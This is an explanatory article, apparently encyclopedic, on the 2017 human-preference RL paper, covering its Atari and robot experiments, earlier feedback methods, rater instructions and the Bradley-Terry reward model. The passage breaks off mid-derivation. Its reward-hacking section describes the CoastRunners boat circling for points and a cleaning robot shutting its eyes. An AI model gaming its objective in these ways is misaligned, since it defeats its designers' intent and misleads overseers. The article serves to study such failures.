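# Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences (2017): The Atari and Simulated-Robot Experiments Behind RLHF

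## The problem of specifying a reward, and earlier attempts to learn it from people

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods that train an AI system on people's judgements of its behaviour, whereas older methods use a score written by a programmer. Chatbot developers now routinely use it to shape how language models answer. Much of that work builds on *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, June 2017), in which six researchers at the AI laboratories OpenAI and DeepMind trained agents to play Atari video games and move simulated robots without a programmed score. People watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and picked the better one. A neural network (the reward model) learned to predict those choices, and the agents learned to behave in ways that it scored highly. The researchers tested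 the method on fifteen standard tasks, eight with robots and seven with games, and on a few behaviours of their own invention.

Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences acknowledges that neither learning from human feedback nor learning from comparisons was new in 2017. Its contribution is easier to see after a look at ordinary reinforcement learning and the problems that hand-written scores cause there.

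### The reinforcement-learning loop

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. At each time step, the agent receives an observation and chooses an action, and the environment returns a reward. In the Atari game Pong, the observation is the picture on the screen (in practice the last four frames, which show which way the ball is moving), and the action is a movement of the paddle. The reward is +1 when the ball gets past the opponent, −1 when it gets past the agent, and 0 on every other step.

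The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. In the 2017 work it is a neural network, and training means adjusting that network's parameters. A trajectory is the record of what happened, observation and action in turn, over a game or any stretch of one. The aim of training is a policy whose trajectories have the highest expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

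$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. Christiano and colleagues set it to 0.99 for Atari, where the agent takes about fifteen steps a second, so a point won four seconds from now is worth a little over half as much as one won immediately.

The reward is the only part of this loop that defines the task. An agent starts Pong with no notion of winning, and if the reward's sign were reversed, it would learn to lose instead. The loop also needs a lot of experience. The Atari agents in the 2017 paper each trained for fifty million steps, or more than 900 hours of play at fifteen steps a second. A person supplying the reward by hand at every step would need about five months of forty-hour weeks to train one agent on one game.

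### Two test beds with a known score

Christiano and colleagues used eight simulated-robot tasks from OpenAI Gym, a public collection of training environments, and ran them in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Some involve balancing, such as keeping a pendulum upright on a cart, and in one an arm has to reach a target. In the rest, a jointed body such as Hopper, Walker or Ant has to travel to the right. The agent sees positions and velocities and controls the joints, and the programmed rewards are short formulas over distances, positions and speeds. The games were BeamRider, Breakout, Enduro, Pong, Q*bert, Seaquest and Space Invaders, all from the Arcade Learning Environment, a standard package of Atari titles. In these games the agent sees only the pixels, and rewards can be rare.

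Both test beds come with a true score, which makes them odd choices at first sight for a method whose purpose is to do without one. But a score that the experimenter can see and the agent cannot is a good check. Christiano and colleagues say that a reward function *r* generates a person's preferences if the person prefers one stretch of behaviour to another whenever *r* adds up to more over it:

$$\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_t r(o^1_t, a^1_t) > \sum_t r(o^2_t, a^2_t)$$

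Here σ¹ and σ² are the two clips, and *o* and *a* are the observations and actions in them. If people's preferences come from *r*, an agent that learns only from those preferences should also collect a high total of *r*, which the experimenter can measure directly. When the true reward is known, the experimenter can also replace the human raters with a synthetic oracle, a program that answers each comparison using that reward. This shows how much of any shortfall comes from the raters and how much from the method.

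The check only works if the score stays hidden from the agent. Atari games show the score on the screen, so the team blacked out that area in all seven games, along with the enemy ship count in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro. Episode endings can also reveal information about the reward. In the standard robot tasks, an episode stops when the robot falls over, and from that alone an agent can learn that falling is special. The team replaced these endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn about from feedback, and in the Atari games it withheld the signals for a lost life or a finished game. It also dropped the Gym formulas' penalty for large torques, because raters can't see torque in a video.

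Such tasks are a limited test of the method. According to a footnote in the paper, the robot rewards are all second-degree polynomials of the inputs, and a simpler way of learning them would have been enough if these tasks had been the only concern. The paper therefore also includes behaviours with no score, such as a backflip, which were judged by eye.

### How hand-written rewards go wrong

CoastRunners is a boat-racing game. Most people take its aim to be finishing the course quickly and ahead of the other boats, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress round the course. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race, so it included the game in an internal racing benchmark. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes how a reinforcement-learning agent found an isolated lagoon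 where it could turn in a wide circle and knock over three targets, timing each lap to reach them just as they reappeared. The agent repeatedly caught fire, rammed other boats and went the wrong way along the track, but its score was on average 20 percent higher than that of human players.

The learning algorithm worked correctly. It found a way to score more points than it could by racing, and more training would only have reinforced that behavior. DeepMind (2020) later attributed the problem to faulty reward shaping. Reward shaping gives an agent small rewards on the way to a goal, and it leaves the best policy unchanged if the rewards are "potential-based", meaning that each one equals the change in some measure of progress. With such rewards, and ignoring discounting, a boat that circled the lagoon back to its starting point would gain nothing overall, but the targets in CoastRunners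 gave new points on every lap.

The general name for this is reward hacking. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) define it as a shortcut that maximizes the objective as written but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". For example, an office-cleaning robot rewarded for seeing no mess may shut its eyes, and one rewarded for cleaning up mess may make more. They distinguish reward hacking from negative side effects, where the objective covers the task but leaves out everything else, so the robot knocks over a vase because going round it is slower. They also distinguish it from the problem of oversight, where the designer could judge the behaviour correctly but it is impractical to do so often enough.

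Amodei and colleagues thought these failures had general causes beyond careless design. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure that tracks success under ordinary conditions stops tracking it once something optimises the measure hard, as happened with the boat. Another is that the agent, or whoever scores it, sees only part of the world, as with the robot that shuts its eyes. A third bears directly on the 2017 project. Some goals are too abstract for a formula, so a neural network will have to learn them, and a learned reward "may be vulnerable to hacking if it has pathologically high values" somewhere in its large space of inputs. That December, Clark and Amodei repeated the worry about rewards extrapolated by neural networks. So Amodei, who co-wrote the 2017 paper, knew before it appeared that learning a reward could introduce new errors while avoiding those of a hand-written one.

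They thought the exchange worthwhile because people can often recognise behaviour that they cannot write a formula for. Demonstrations also avoid the need to write a formula. An agent can copy examples of a task done well, or it can work out a reward function that would explain them (inverse reinforcement learning) and train on that. Clark and Amodei expected that demonstrations would have kept the boat on the course, since nearly all humans try to finish. But a person has to be able to give the demonstration, and Christiano and colleagues point out that a person could hardly steer a robot with many joints and a very non-human shape. People can still judge what such an agent does by itself. Clark and Amodei guessed that "a very small amount of evaluative feedback" might have been enough to stop the boat from circling.

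*Concrete Problems* had already described a setting it calls semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward on only a small fraction of steps or episodes but must do well on all of them. One proposed solution is to train a model to predict the reward where the agent can't see it. The paper's toy example is an agent that learns Atari from a few direct reward signals and otherwise relies on the score shown on the screen. Christiano and Amodei, who co-wrote that paper, were also on the 2017 team, which made the task harder by blacking out the score and replacing the reward signals with human comparisons.

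### What earlier methods asked of people

The most direct way to use human feedback is to treat it as the reward and run an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm on it. This has had some success, for instance in tuning the controller of a prosthetic arm and in training a software agent to behave in an online chat room. But if a trainer praises each step in the right direction and forgets to punish steps back, the agent can collect reward forever by repeating the same loop. Researchers call these loops positive reward cycles. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) cites earlier studies in which they often led to unintended behaviour.

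TAMER, short for Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement, avoids the loop by changing what the agent maximises. As Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, describe it, a person watches the agent and presses one key for good and another for bad. The agent learns a model of the trainer, a function Ĥ(s, a) that predicts how much approval action *a* will earn in state *s*. In their experiments Ĥ was a weighted sum of features. Whenever the trainer gave a signal *h*, the program compared it with the prediction and moved the weights *w* a small step α to close the gap:

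$$w \leftarrow w + \alpha\,(h - w \cdot f)\,f$$

where *f* is the list of feature values for the action just taken. If no key press came the weights stayed put, since silence might only mean that the trainer had stopped paying attention. The agent then took whichever action had the highest predicted approval right now, with no adding up of future rewards. Knox and Stone reasoned that an attentive trainer has already thought about the consequences, so that the signal is a verdict on the action itself. An agent that never adds up future praise has no reason to go in circles to collect it.

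This worked quickly. Nine people trained agents to play Tetris, each after two practice runs, and by the third game the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game, while the other methods that Knox and Stone list were clearing five or almost none. At least a quarter of the trainers could not program. But most trainers stopped giving feedback by the fifth game because they did not think they could get the agent to play any better, while the best automatic methods reached hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Tetris also suited the method because it required less than one decision a second. In Mountain Car, where a simulated car has to rock its way up a hill, decisions came about every 150 milliseconds, so the program had to spread the feedback from each key press over the actions of the preceding 0.2 to 0.6 seconds.

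Knox and Stone suspected that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, which would mean that the feedback Ĥ models changes during training. To test this, MacGlashan and colleagues had people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, train a virtual dog to walk to a goal without crossing certain cells. The trainers rated every step on a slider from −50 (a mild electric shock) to 50 (praise and treats). The dog followed a script. For two rounds it behaved badly, alright or well, depending on the group, and in the third round it behaved in the same alright way for every group. The first step of the third round received an average rating of +9.8 from people who had seen a bad dog, −18.3 from those who had seen an alright one and −10.8 from those who had seen a good one.

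Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), accordingly reads feedback as a judgement relative to the agent's current behaviour. Reinforcement learning has a quantity for this, the advantage:

$$A^\pi(s,a) = Q^\pi(s,a) - V^\pi(s)$$

*Q* is the expected reward from taking action *a* and then following the current policy π, and *V* is the expected reward from following π throughout. An action better than what the agent usually does has a positive advantage, which shrinks to zero as the agent learns to take that action routinely, much as a trainer's praise tapers off. COACH uses the human signal in place of the advantage in a standard update, adjusting the policy directly without learning a model of the reward.

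With COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues taught a small wheeled robot five behaviours, such as following a ball, in under two minutes each. TAMER, on the same robot, learned three of the five and tended to forget. In one test, the trainer first taught the robot to stay still near a ball, using a rapid burst of rewards that added up to a large number. Later the robot correctly stayed still and got a single reward. This was less than TAMER had predicted, so TAMER lowered its estimate for staying still, and the robot began to move. The comparison may have favoured COACH, because the trainer was a co-author of the paper and used techniques that TAMER does not support. The "convergent" in COACH's name has not held up well either. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) analysed COACH under three kinds of feedback,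 including the advantage kind it was designed for, and found that it can behave sub-optimally under all of them. They proposed a variant and proved that it converges.

TAMER and COACH are based on different assumptions about what a key press means. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, 2019), a survey of the field, concludes that whether these algorithms converge depends critically on whether people give the kind of feedback the algorithm assumes. One can infer from the dog experiment that asking for comparisons avoids part of this problem, because a trainer whose standards have risen may stop praising either of two attempts and still know which is better. Christiano and colleagues themselves chose comparisons because people gave them more consistently than scores.

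In 2012, Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had already proposed a way to learn from comparisons in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*. An expert would see short runs of two policies that started from the same state and say which run was better. The method assumed that the expert had a target policy in mind. It used each answer to update a probability distribution over possible targets, then chose the next question with the aim of finding the target in as few questions as possible. Christiano and colleagues say that their own way of asking people closely follows this one. They also note that the earlier method assumed the target policy was a linear function of hand-coded features and required the system to be able to return to a chosen state to start both runs there. The answers in its experiments came from the statistical model, not a human expert.

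Riad Akrour and his co-authors came closest to the 2017 system in papers from 2012 and 2014. They asked for preferences between whole trajectories, fitted a reward function to the answers and optimised behaviour against it. The 2017 paper describes its algorithm as following the same basic approach, but applies it to larger problems. Akrour and his colleagues worked on small discrete problems and on continuous ones with four degrees of freedom, where they could assume that the reward was a weighted sum of hand-coded features.

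### What the 2017 team wanted to add

Paul Christiano, Tom Brown and Dario Amodei of OpenAI wrote the paper with Jan Leike, Miljan Martic and Shane Legg of DeepMind. DeepMind announced the work on 12 June 2017 and OpenAI on 13 June, and both described it as a collaboration on AI safety. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) explains that using a simple proxy for a complex goal, or getting the goal slightly wrong, can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour, so it would be safer if people did not have to write goal functions at all. In *Learning through human feedback*, Leike, Martic and Legg (2017) put more weight on who does the teaching. They wanted people with no technical experience to be able to tell a system what to do, and to step in when it went wrong.

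The paper turns this into four requirements. A solution should

1. work on tasks where people can recognise the desired behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it,
2. let non-expert users teach the agent,
3. scale to large problems, and
4. be economical with the users' feedback.

TAMER arguably met all of these but the third, and it is on the third and fourth together that Christiano and colleagues part company with the earlier work. They object that COACH learns only while a trainer is there giving feedback, which rules it out for Atari, where an agent may need thousands of hours of experience. TAMER did learn a model that could stand in for the absent trainer, but on much simpler tasks, where a good policy came relatively quickly. (A version with a deep network, Deep TAMER, followed in 2018, and according to Zhang and colleagues its agent ended up outperforming the people who had trained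 it.)

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* presents its key contribution as scaling human feedback up to deep reinforcement learning, which made much more complex behaviours possible. It does not claim to have invented reward learning. The reward model became a deep neural network that needed no hand-engineered features, so it could work from a game's raw pixels. The physics tasks had dozens of degrees of freedom, compared with four in Akrour's. Working at this scale required changes to the method, including the use of standard deep-learning algorithms to train the policy and a design in which the agent acts, people are asked for feedback, and the reward model is fitted, all at the same time.

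Christiano and colleagues needed less human time per comparison than Akrour and colleagues, mostly because they showed people clips of a second or two instead of whole trajectories. By their count, they gathered about a hundred times as many comparisons in less than ten times the human time.

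## How people compared clips of behaviour

Christiano and colleagues built a system that runs three processes at the same time. The first trains the policy. As the agent plays the game or moves the robot, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the policy to collect more reward, and a reward model supplies the reward for each step. The second process cuts pairs of short clips from the agent's behaviour and shows them to a person to compare. The third adjusts the reward model to fit the comparisons made so far, and the updated model is then used to train the policy.

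The agent receives only a reward number at each step, never the comparisons themselves. The part that learns the goal is therefore separate from the part that learns the behaviour, and a developer can replace one without changing the other. OpenAI later released a public version, RL-Teacher, with the same separation. According to *Gathering human feedback*, it contains a reward model that plugs into any agent, an example agent and a web page for the raters, and has less than 1,000 lines of code, excluding the agents.

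The three processes work at very different speeds. Matthew Rahtz, who rebuilt the system as a side project and described the work in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper* (2018), explains in the notes to his code how he dealt with this. The agent produces far more clips than anyone can watch, so his program discards a new clip unless the queue to the rater is empty. It keeps every judgement, because judgements are scarce. When he trained an agent to keep level with other cars in the racing game Enduro, the run took about two and a half hours, including an hour to collect the first 500 comparisons. With saved comparisons, it took half an hour.

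People also labelled clips at an irregular rate. Contractors signed up for slots in a spreadsheet, and if the server ran out of clips they waited a minute and refreshed the page. On the Hopper task, one contractor strayed from the schedule and the agent's progress became uneven. On the Atari games, Christiano and colleagues suspected that bursts of labelling had concentrated comparisons on narrow parts of a game.

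### One comparison

The rater sees two clips side by side. A robot clip lasts 1.5 seconds, which is 15 to 60 time steps depending on the task, and an Atari clip lasts 25 time steps, or about 1.7 seconds. The program tends to choose pairs for which the reward model's predictions are least certain. The rater picks one of four buttons below the clips, either by clicking or with the arrow keys.

| Answer | Key | What the database stores |
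|---|---|---|
| Left is better | left | both clips, with weight 1 on the left and 0 on the right |
| Right is better | right | both clips, with weight 0 on the left and 1 on the right |
| It's a tie | up | both clips, with weight ½ on each |
| Can't tell | down | nothing |

Each stored record is a triple (σ¹, σ², μ), where σ¹ and σ² are the two clips and μ is a pair of weights showing which one the person preferred. The reward model has to predict μ from the total reward it gives to each clip.

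A tie is informative because it means the two clips should get about the same total reward. "Can't tell" adds no information, and the team asked the Atari raters to use it only when they were truly confused. Ties could have been a problem in games where points are rare, since the synthetic oracle answers "tie" whenever neither clip scores. Christiano and colleagues say that ties never made up a large majority of their data, because a 25-step clip is more likely to contain a point than a single moment is. Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) extended the method in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* and did get a high proportion of ties in two games with very rare rewards, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge.

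The two clips almost always start from different situations, because Christiano and colleagues did not assume that they could reset the system to a chosen state, as Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli had assumed. For example, one clip might show a ship under heavy fire while the other shows a ship in an empty sky.

Raters took three to five seconds on average to answer each comparison. At that speed, the 700 comparisons for a robot task take 35 to 60 minutes, and the 5,500 for an Atari game take four and a half to seven and a half hours. The paper's upper figure is five hours, so the Atari raters must have worked at the fast end of that range. Comparisons were slower in other work: Ibarz and colleagues estimated 750 an hour, a little under five seconds each, and Rahtz's 500 took about an hour, or about seven seconds each.

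A choice between two clips conveys at most one bit of information, and Ibarz and colleagues put the total at only a few hundred bits per hour per person. In their own human-labelled runs, between 5 and 10 percent of the answers were mistakes.

### The contractors' instructions

The instructions began with a general rule to pick the clip "in which better things happen" and judge only events visible in the clip, followed by a sentence or two on each task. Before comparing clips of an Atari game, raters had to play it for five minutes, because a newcomer can rarely tell from short clips what a game is about.

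The rule for Hopper, a one-legged robot, is that the centre of the body should move to the right, and moving left is worse than not moving at all. If the two clips are roughly tied on that, the one with the higher centre wins. For Ant, a four-legged robot, standing upright comes first, and failing that the centre should be as high as possible. Speed to the right decides only if both robots are upright or neither is. For Reacher, an arm that has to touch a target, being near it for part of the clip and far for the rest is worse than staying at a middling distance throughout. A rater who follows this rule penalizes large distances more than proportionally, as a squared penalty would.

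The researchers wrote the goal in English, with priorities and tie-breakers, and the raters applied it to video clips. The method removes the need to translate "upright" into joint angles or "shoot enemy ships" into pixels. This saves a lot of work for Atari but little for the standard robot tasks, where a short formula exists. It also makes the goal easy to change. The ordinary instruction for Enduro is to pass as many cars as possible. For a second version, "even mode", the researchers could leave the program alone and tell raters to prefer clips in which the car neither passes others nor gets passed.

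The paper's claim about non-expert teachers does not apply to every experiment. Contractors who knew nothing of the algorithm gave most of the feedback, but one author judged the clips for Reacher and Cheetah because time was short. The authors also judged the invented behaviours, including driving level with other cars in Enduro.

The instructions told raters to "only decide on events you actually witness". The rater judged the second or two on the screen, and reinforcement learning worked out which actions would lead to more of the behaviour the rater preferred. In TAMER, the trainer had to do this thinking ahead. The Atari instructions accordingly told raters to ignore how many lives an agent had left or which level it had reached. If the agent was already dead when the clip started, they should treat the clip as average play, but if the clip might contain even one frame of the death,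 they should treat it as definitely bad.

The wording of instructions can add a goal that the score lacks, as that rule about dying does. Ibarz and colleagues gave their contractors the same instruction to judge only the visible outcome. In Montezuma's Revenge, the rater marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalize death, and the agent became passive.

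Researchers still use instructions of this kind. In *S-EPOA* (2024), a study of simulated robots, raters compared 1.5-second clips. For a walking robot, they were to prefer the one standing upright or, if both or neither were upright, the one moving faster to the right. The raters were the paper's own authors.

### Keeping the goal out of other channels

The team blacked out the on-screen scores so that the agent could learn about the task only from the comparisons. Otherwise the reward model could have learned to read the score.

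Episode endings can leak information about the task more subtly. Suppose a reward model has learned nothing and gives +1 for every step. If the episode ends when Hopper falls, the agent will learn to stay upright to keep collecting reward, without any human comparisons. The experimenter would then wrongly credit the raters for the good score. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks for reward learning, includes a pair that tests for this effect. The agent can either move back and forth until time runs out or step into a state that ends the episode. Every step earns +1 in one version and −1 in the other. An algorithm biased towards ending episodes early will do well on the second version and fail the first.

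*Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) shows how large the effect is in practice. Its experiments use GAIL, a method that rewards an agent for behaviour that a classifier cannot tell from an expert's. Agents given only positive rewards failed in every environment, and their episodes always ran to the time limit. Agents given only negative rewards succeeded when completing the task was the only way to end an episode. When there were other ways, they ended episodes sooner and succeeded less often.

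Christiano and colleagues justify removing variable-length episodes only as a way to stop this leak, but their method had a second reason to need it. Comparisons determine rewards only up to a constant. Add *c* to the reward of every step, and the totals for two 25-step clips both rise by 25*c*, so their difference stays the same:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{25}\left(\hat r^1_t + c\right) - \sum_{t=1}^{25}\left(\hat r^2_t + c\right) = \sum_{t=1}^{25}\hat r^1_t - \sum_{t=1}^{25}\hat r^2_t$$

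Adding a constant *c* to the reward at every step does no harm if episodes never end, because every policy collects the same amount of it. If episodes can end, a positive *c* rewards the agent for prolonging them and a negative *c* rewards it for ending them early, and raters' comparisons can't correct this.

The team removed the early endings, which also removed this problem. Each Atari game still restarted after the last life, but training treated successive plays as one continuous game. The synthetic oracle counted the end of a game as a penalty in every game except Pong.

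Ibarz and colleagues copied these measures and found that they can change the task. In Seaquest, the player steers a submarine that must come up for air. The agent did not learn to surface in any of their setups, because it gained more from the extra time spent shooting than it lost from the small penalty for the end of the game.

### Comparisons or scores

Christiano and colleagues tested which parts of the system mattered by changing one at a time and retraining. They chose pairs of clips at random, used one reward model instead of several, removed a safeguard against overfitting, or collected all the comparisons at the start. One other variant replaced comparisons with scores, and another replaced clips with single frames.

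All these tests used the synthetic oracle, with 700 labels and five runs for each robot task, and 5,500 labels and three runs for each game (two for BeamRider in the test with scores). They therefore measure how much a reward model can learn from each kind of answer, but not how consistently people answer. The team chose comparisons mainly because people answer them more consistently. Christiano and colleagues noticed this advantage especially on the robot tasks, but they give no figures.

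In the test with scores, the oracle supplied the true total reward *R* of each clip, and the reward model learned to reproduce it by minimising the squared error:

$$\text{loss} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left(\sum_t \hat r(o^i_t, a^i_t) - R(\sigma^i)\right)^2$$

On the robots, training on comparisons worked much better than fitting numerical totals. The researchers attribute this to the wide variation in the size of the rewards, which makes the numbers hard to fit. Suppose three clips have true totals of 2, 3 and 100. Missing the last by 10 adds 100 to the sum of squared errors, while scoring both of the others at 2.5 adds only 0.5. Fitting therefore focuses on the large total and mostly neglects the difference between 2 and 3, which may be what a struggling agent needs to learn. Comparing the first two clips trains the model on that difference alone.

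On individual Atari games, comparisons and scores gave significantly different results, but neither was consistently better. The team had clipped the Atari rewards, so the model effectively had to predict only their sign, and large rewards could not dominate the rest. Clipping would not have made scores work well on the simulated robots, because the relative size of the rewards matters for learning those tasks.

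Comparisons are robust in this way, but they don't record how large a difference is. Ibarz and colleagues point out that comparing rewards of 10 and 11 produces the same label as comparing rewards of 10 and 100. A reward model can learn that 100 is much more than 11 only if it happens to get pairs that link them through values in between. Ibarz and colleagues give this as another reason for the trouble in Seaquest, where the comparisons did not show how many more points the game gives for bringing divers to the surface than for shooting enemies.

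Later evidence on whether comparisons suit people better than ratings is mixed. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) supports the 2017 choice of comparisons, saying that they are generally easier to give than ratings and less prone to bias, though each one carries relatively little information. But in *Rating-based Reinforcement Learning* (2023), twenty people judged three of the 2017 robot tasks using both methods, and they gave about 14 ratings a minute against 8.7 comparisons. They also felt they did better with ratings. Each comparison involves two clips, though, so people judged more than 17 clips a minute when comparing. Speed also doesn't test the 2017 argument for comparisons, which was about consistency.

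### How long a clip should be

The researchers tested single frames only on the simulated robots, because the Atari reward model takes four consecutive frames as input. Performance differed greatly between single frames and clips, and the researchers concluded that they would have needed significantly more comparisons to get the same results from single frames.

Christiano and colleagues chose clips of one to two seconds based on how long raters took to compare them. People needed a while to understand the situation in even a very short clip, so shortening it further saved hardly any time. For longer clips, rating time grew roughly in proportion to length. The team also found that longer clips taught the reward model more per clip but less per frame. Lengthening a very short clip therefore adds information for hardly any extra rating time, but once rating time grows in proportion to length,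 doubling the clip doubles the time and less than doubles the information. The team tried to pick the shortest clip length at which rating time had begun to grow this way.

*SP3O* (2026) treats the trade-off more formally. It assumes a rater can watch *N* time steps in total, which gives *N*/(2*L*) pairs of clips of length *L*. With 3,000 steps, a rater can compare 1,500 pairs of single steps but only 60 pairs of 25-step clips, and fewer pairs make the estimate noisier. The rater in this model also judges how promising the last state of the clip is, and may misjudge it, which affects the comparison more when the clip is shorter. The best length balances the two errors. The 2017 instructions tried to avoid the second error by telling raters to judge only what they saw, and the 2017 team was trying to save raters' time rather than reduce the number of time steps they watched.

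Results from other experiments differ on how long clips should be. In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022), tests with synthetic preferences and clips of 1 to 20 steps showed a large benefit from longer clips in some conditions and none in others. In the human study in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026), people rated clips of Reacher and Hopper. The researchers judged 50-step clips too short to assess the behaviour, but went no higher than 200 steps because much longer clips tend to be harder for the reward-learning methods. In the 2017 experiments, the Q*bert agent trained with human feedback never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that this was because short clips of that game were confusing to judge.

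### The share of experience judged, and the cost

On Atari, raters made 5,500 comparisons of two 25-step clips while the agent took fifty million steps:

$$\frac{5{,}500 \times 2 \times 25}{50{,}000{,}000} = \frac{275{,}000}{50{,}000{,}000} = 0.55\%$$

"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" says in its abstract that people gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions, which fits the Atari experiments. The abstract on the conference's website gives a figure of about 0.1 percent, and Leike and colleagues also wrote "around 0.1%" in DeepMind's announcement. The smaller number may be an earlier estimate that the team corrected, but it understates the share for Atari about fivefold.

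In the shorter training runs, people saw more than 1 percent of the agent's experience. OpenAI reported that Hopper learned its backflip from about 900 comparisons over some 70 hours of simulated experience. If no clip appeared twice, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips make 45 minutes of video, or 1.1 percent of the total. In Enduro, learning to drive level with other cars took roughly 1,300 comparisons over four million frames, or 1.6 percent if each frame counts as one step.

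The share of the agent's steps that raters judged also changed during a run. On Atari, raters made the first 500 comparisons on clips from an untrained policy, and were then asked for comparisons less often as training went on. If the team kept to its published schedule, raters judged about 1.5 percent of the steps in the first tenth of training and about 0.2 percent in the last tenth.

Christiano and colleagues counted 5,000 comparisons as five hours of a rater's work, for an agent that trained on more than 900 hours of play. At the US minimum wage, those five hours would cost about $36. A training run took about a day on a rented machine with sixteen processors and one graphics card, which cost about $700 a month, or roughly $25 per run. Because the computing already cost nearly as much as the people, the researchers argued that reducing human feedback further would soon bring diminishing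 returns.

The estimates for labour and computing are both at the low end. Labour comes to about $48 at the 750 comparisons an hour that Ibarz and colleagues assumed, and about $72 at Rahtz's pace. Neither amount includes pay for the five minutes of play or for time spent waiting when the server runs out of clips. The $25 for computing covers one successful run. Rahtz found that settings he had thought reliable succeeded only one time in three, so he had to repeat every experiment, and he spent about $850 on computing over eight months.

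## Fitting a reward model to the comparisons

By the end of a run on an Atari game, the database holds about 5,500 comparisons, each recording only which of two clips a person preferred. But the policy needs a reward at every one of its fifty million steps. To provide it, Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model, r̂, a neural network that takes a single step as input and outputs one number. Nobody knows the right number for any step, so they trained the network to predict people's choices. This required a formula that turns the network's numbers into the probability of a choice.

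### The preference formula

The formula adds up the predicted rewards over each clip. The probability that a person prefers clip σ¹ to clip σ² then depends exponentially on the two sums:

$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t)}{\exp \sum_t \hat r(o^1_t, a^1_t) + \exp \sum_t \hat r(o^2_t, a^2_t)}$$

Only the difference between the sums matters. If we call them S₁ and S₂ and divide through by exp S₁, we get

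$$\hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(S_1 - S_2)}}$$

Suppose the first clip's rewards add up to 2.0 and the second's to 1.0. The gap is 1, and the formula gives a 73 percent chance that the person picks the first clip. Sums of 12.0 and 11.0 would give the same 73 percent. Equal sums give 50 percent, and a gap of 3 gives 95 percent.

This is the Bradley–Terry model. According to *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (2023), Zermelo documented it in 1928, and Bradley and Terry rediscovered it independently in 1952. Psychologists use a version called the Luce–Shepard choice rule to describe how people choose between options. The same idea underlies chess players' Elo ratings, according to *Generalized Bradley-Terry Models for Score Estimation from Paired Comparisons* (2023). In the usual Elo formula, a lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one, so a gap of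 1 in summed reward corresponds to about 174 Elo points. The main difference is that a chess player has a single rating, whereas a clip's rating is the sum of its steps' rewards.

Using that sum means assuming that a rater's choice depends only on the total reward in each clip, not on when in the clip something happens. Christiano and colleagues note that they could reasonably have given later steps less weight, as the agent's own objective does.

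Knox and Stone, who built TAMER, questioned the assumption with four colleagues in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*. They described two clips of a fast-moving car. In one, the car is heading for a brick wall but has not hit it yet. In the other, it escapes a crash with only a scrape. The scrape lowers the second clip's total reward below the first's, so the formula predicts that most people will prefer the first. They suspected that their readers would prefer the second. They proposed scoring a clip by its regret, which measures how far its actions fall short of the best ones available. They then asked people on Mechanical Turk for preferences about a simple delivery task on a grid. Regret predicted these choices better than summed reward did and led to better policies.

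But a grid is much simpler than an Atari game, so the result may not carry over to the 2017 experiments. The contractors in those experiments had instructions to judge only what they saw in the clip, and a rater who follows those instructions should choose roughly as the formula assumes.

### The loss, and how a label on a clip reaches each step

The training procedure adjusts r̂ to make a quantity called the cross-entropy loss as small as possible. For each stored comparison, with weights μ(1) and μ(2) recording the person's answer, it adds a cost:

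$$\text{loss}(\hat r) = -\sum_{\text{comparisons}} \Big( \mu(1)\,\ln \hat P + \mu(2)\,\ln (1 - \hat P) \Big)$$

Here P̂ is the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip.

In the example, the loss is −ln 0.73, or 0.31, if the person picks the first clip, and −ln 0.27, or 1.31, if they pick the second. The loss is small when the model gave the chosen clip a high probability, and it grows quickly as that probability approaches zero.

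A tie puts a weight of ½ on each clip. Its loss is 0.81 when the model gives one clip a 73 percent chance of winning, and falls to its minimum of ln 2, or 0.693, when the model gives each clip 50 percent. The loss therefore can't reach zero on a database that contains ties. By 1970 statisticians had extended the Bradley–Terry model to give ties their own probability, but Christiano and colleagues used the basic version, in which one clip always wins.

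This floor makes the raw loss hard to interpret, so Ibarz and colleagues plotted the loss against the lowest value that the share of ties allowed. In several games the loss was close to the floor. In Enduro it was more than four times the floor, yet the agent learned to play well. Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so the synthetic oracle often preferred one of two nearly identical clips because it scored one point more. The reward model missed many of these small differences but learned to recognize important events, such as crashes.

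The loss judges only whole clips, so how does the model learn which moment in a clip was the good one? Calculus gives the direction in which training pushes the reward of any single step *t* in the first clip:

$$-\frac{\partial\, \text{loss}}{\partial \hat r^1_t} = \mu(1) - \hat P[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2]$$

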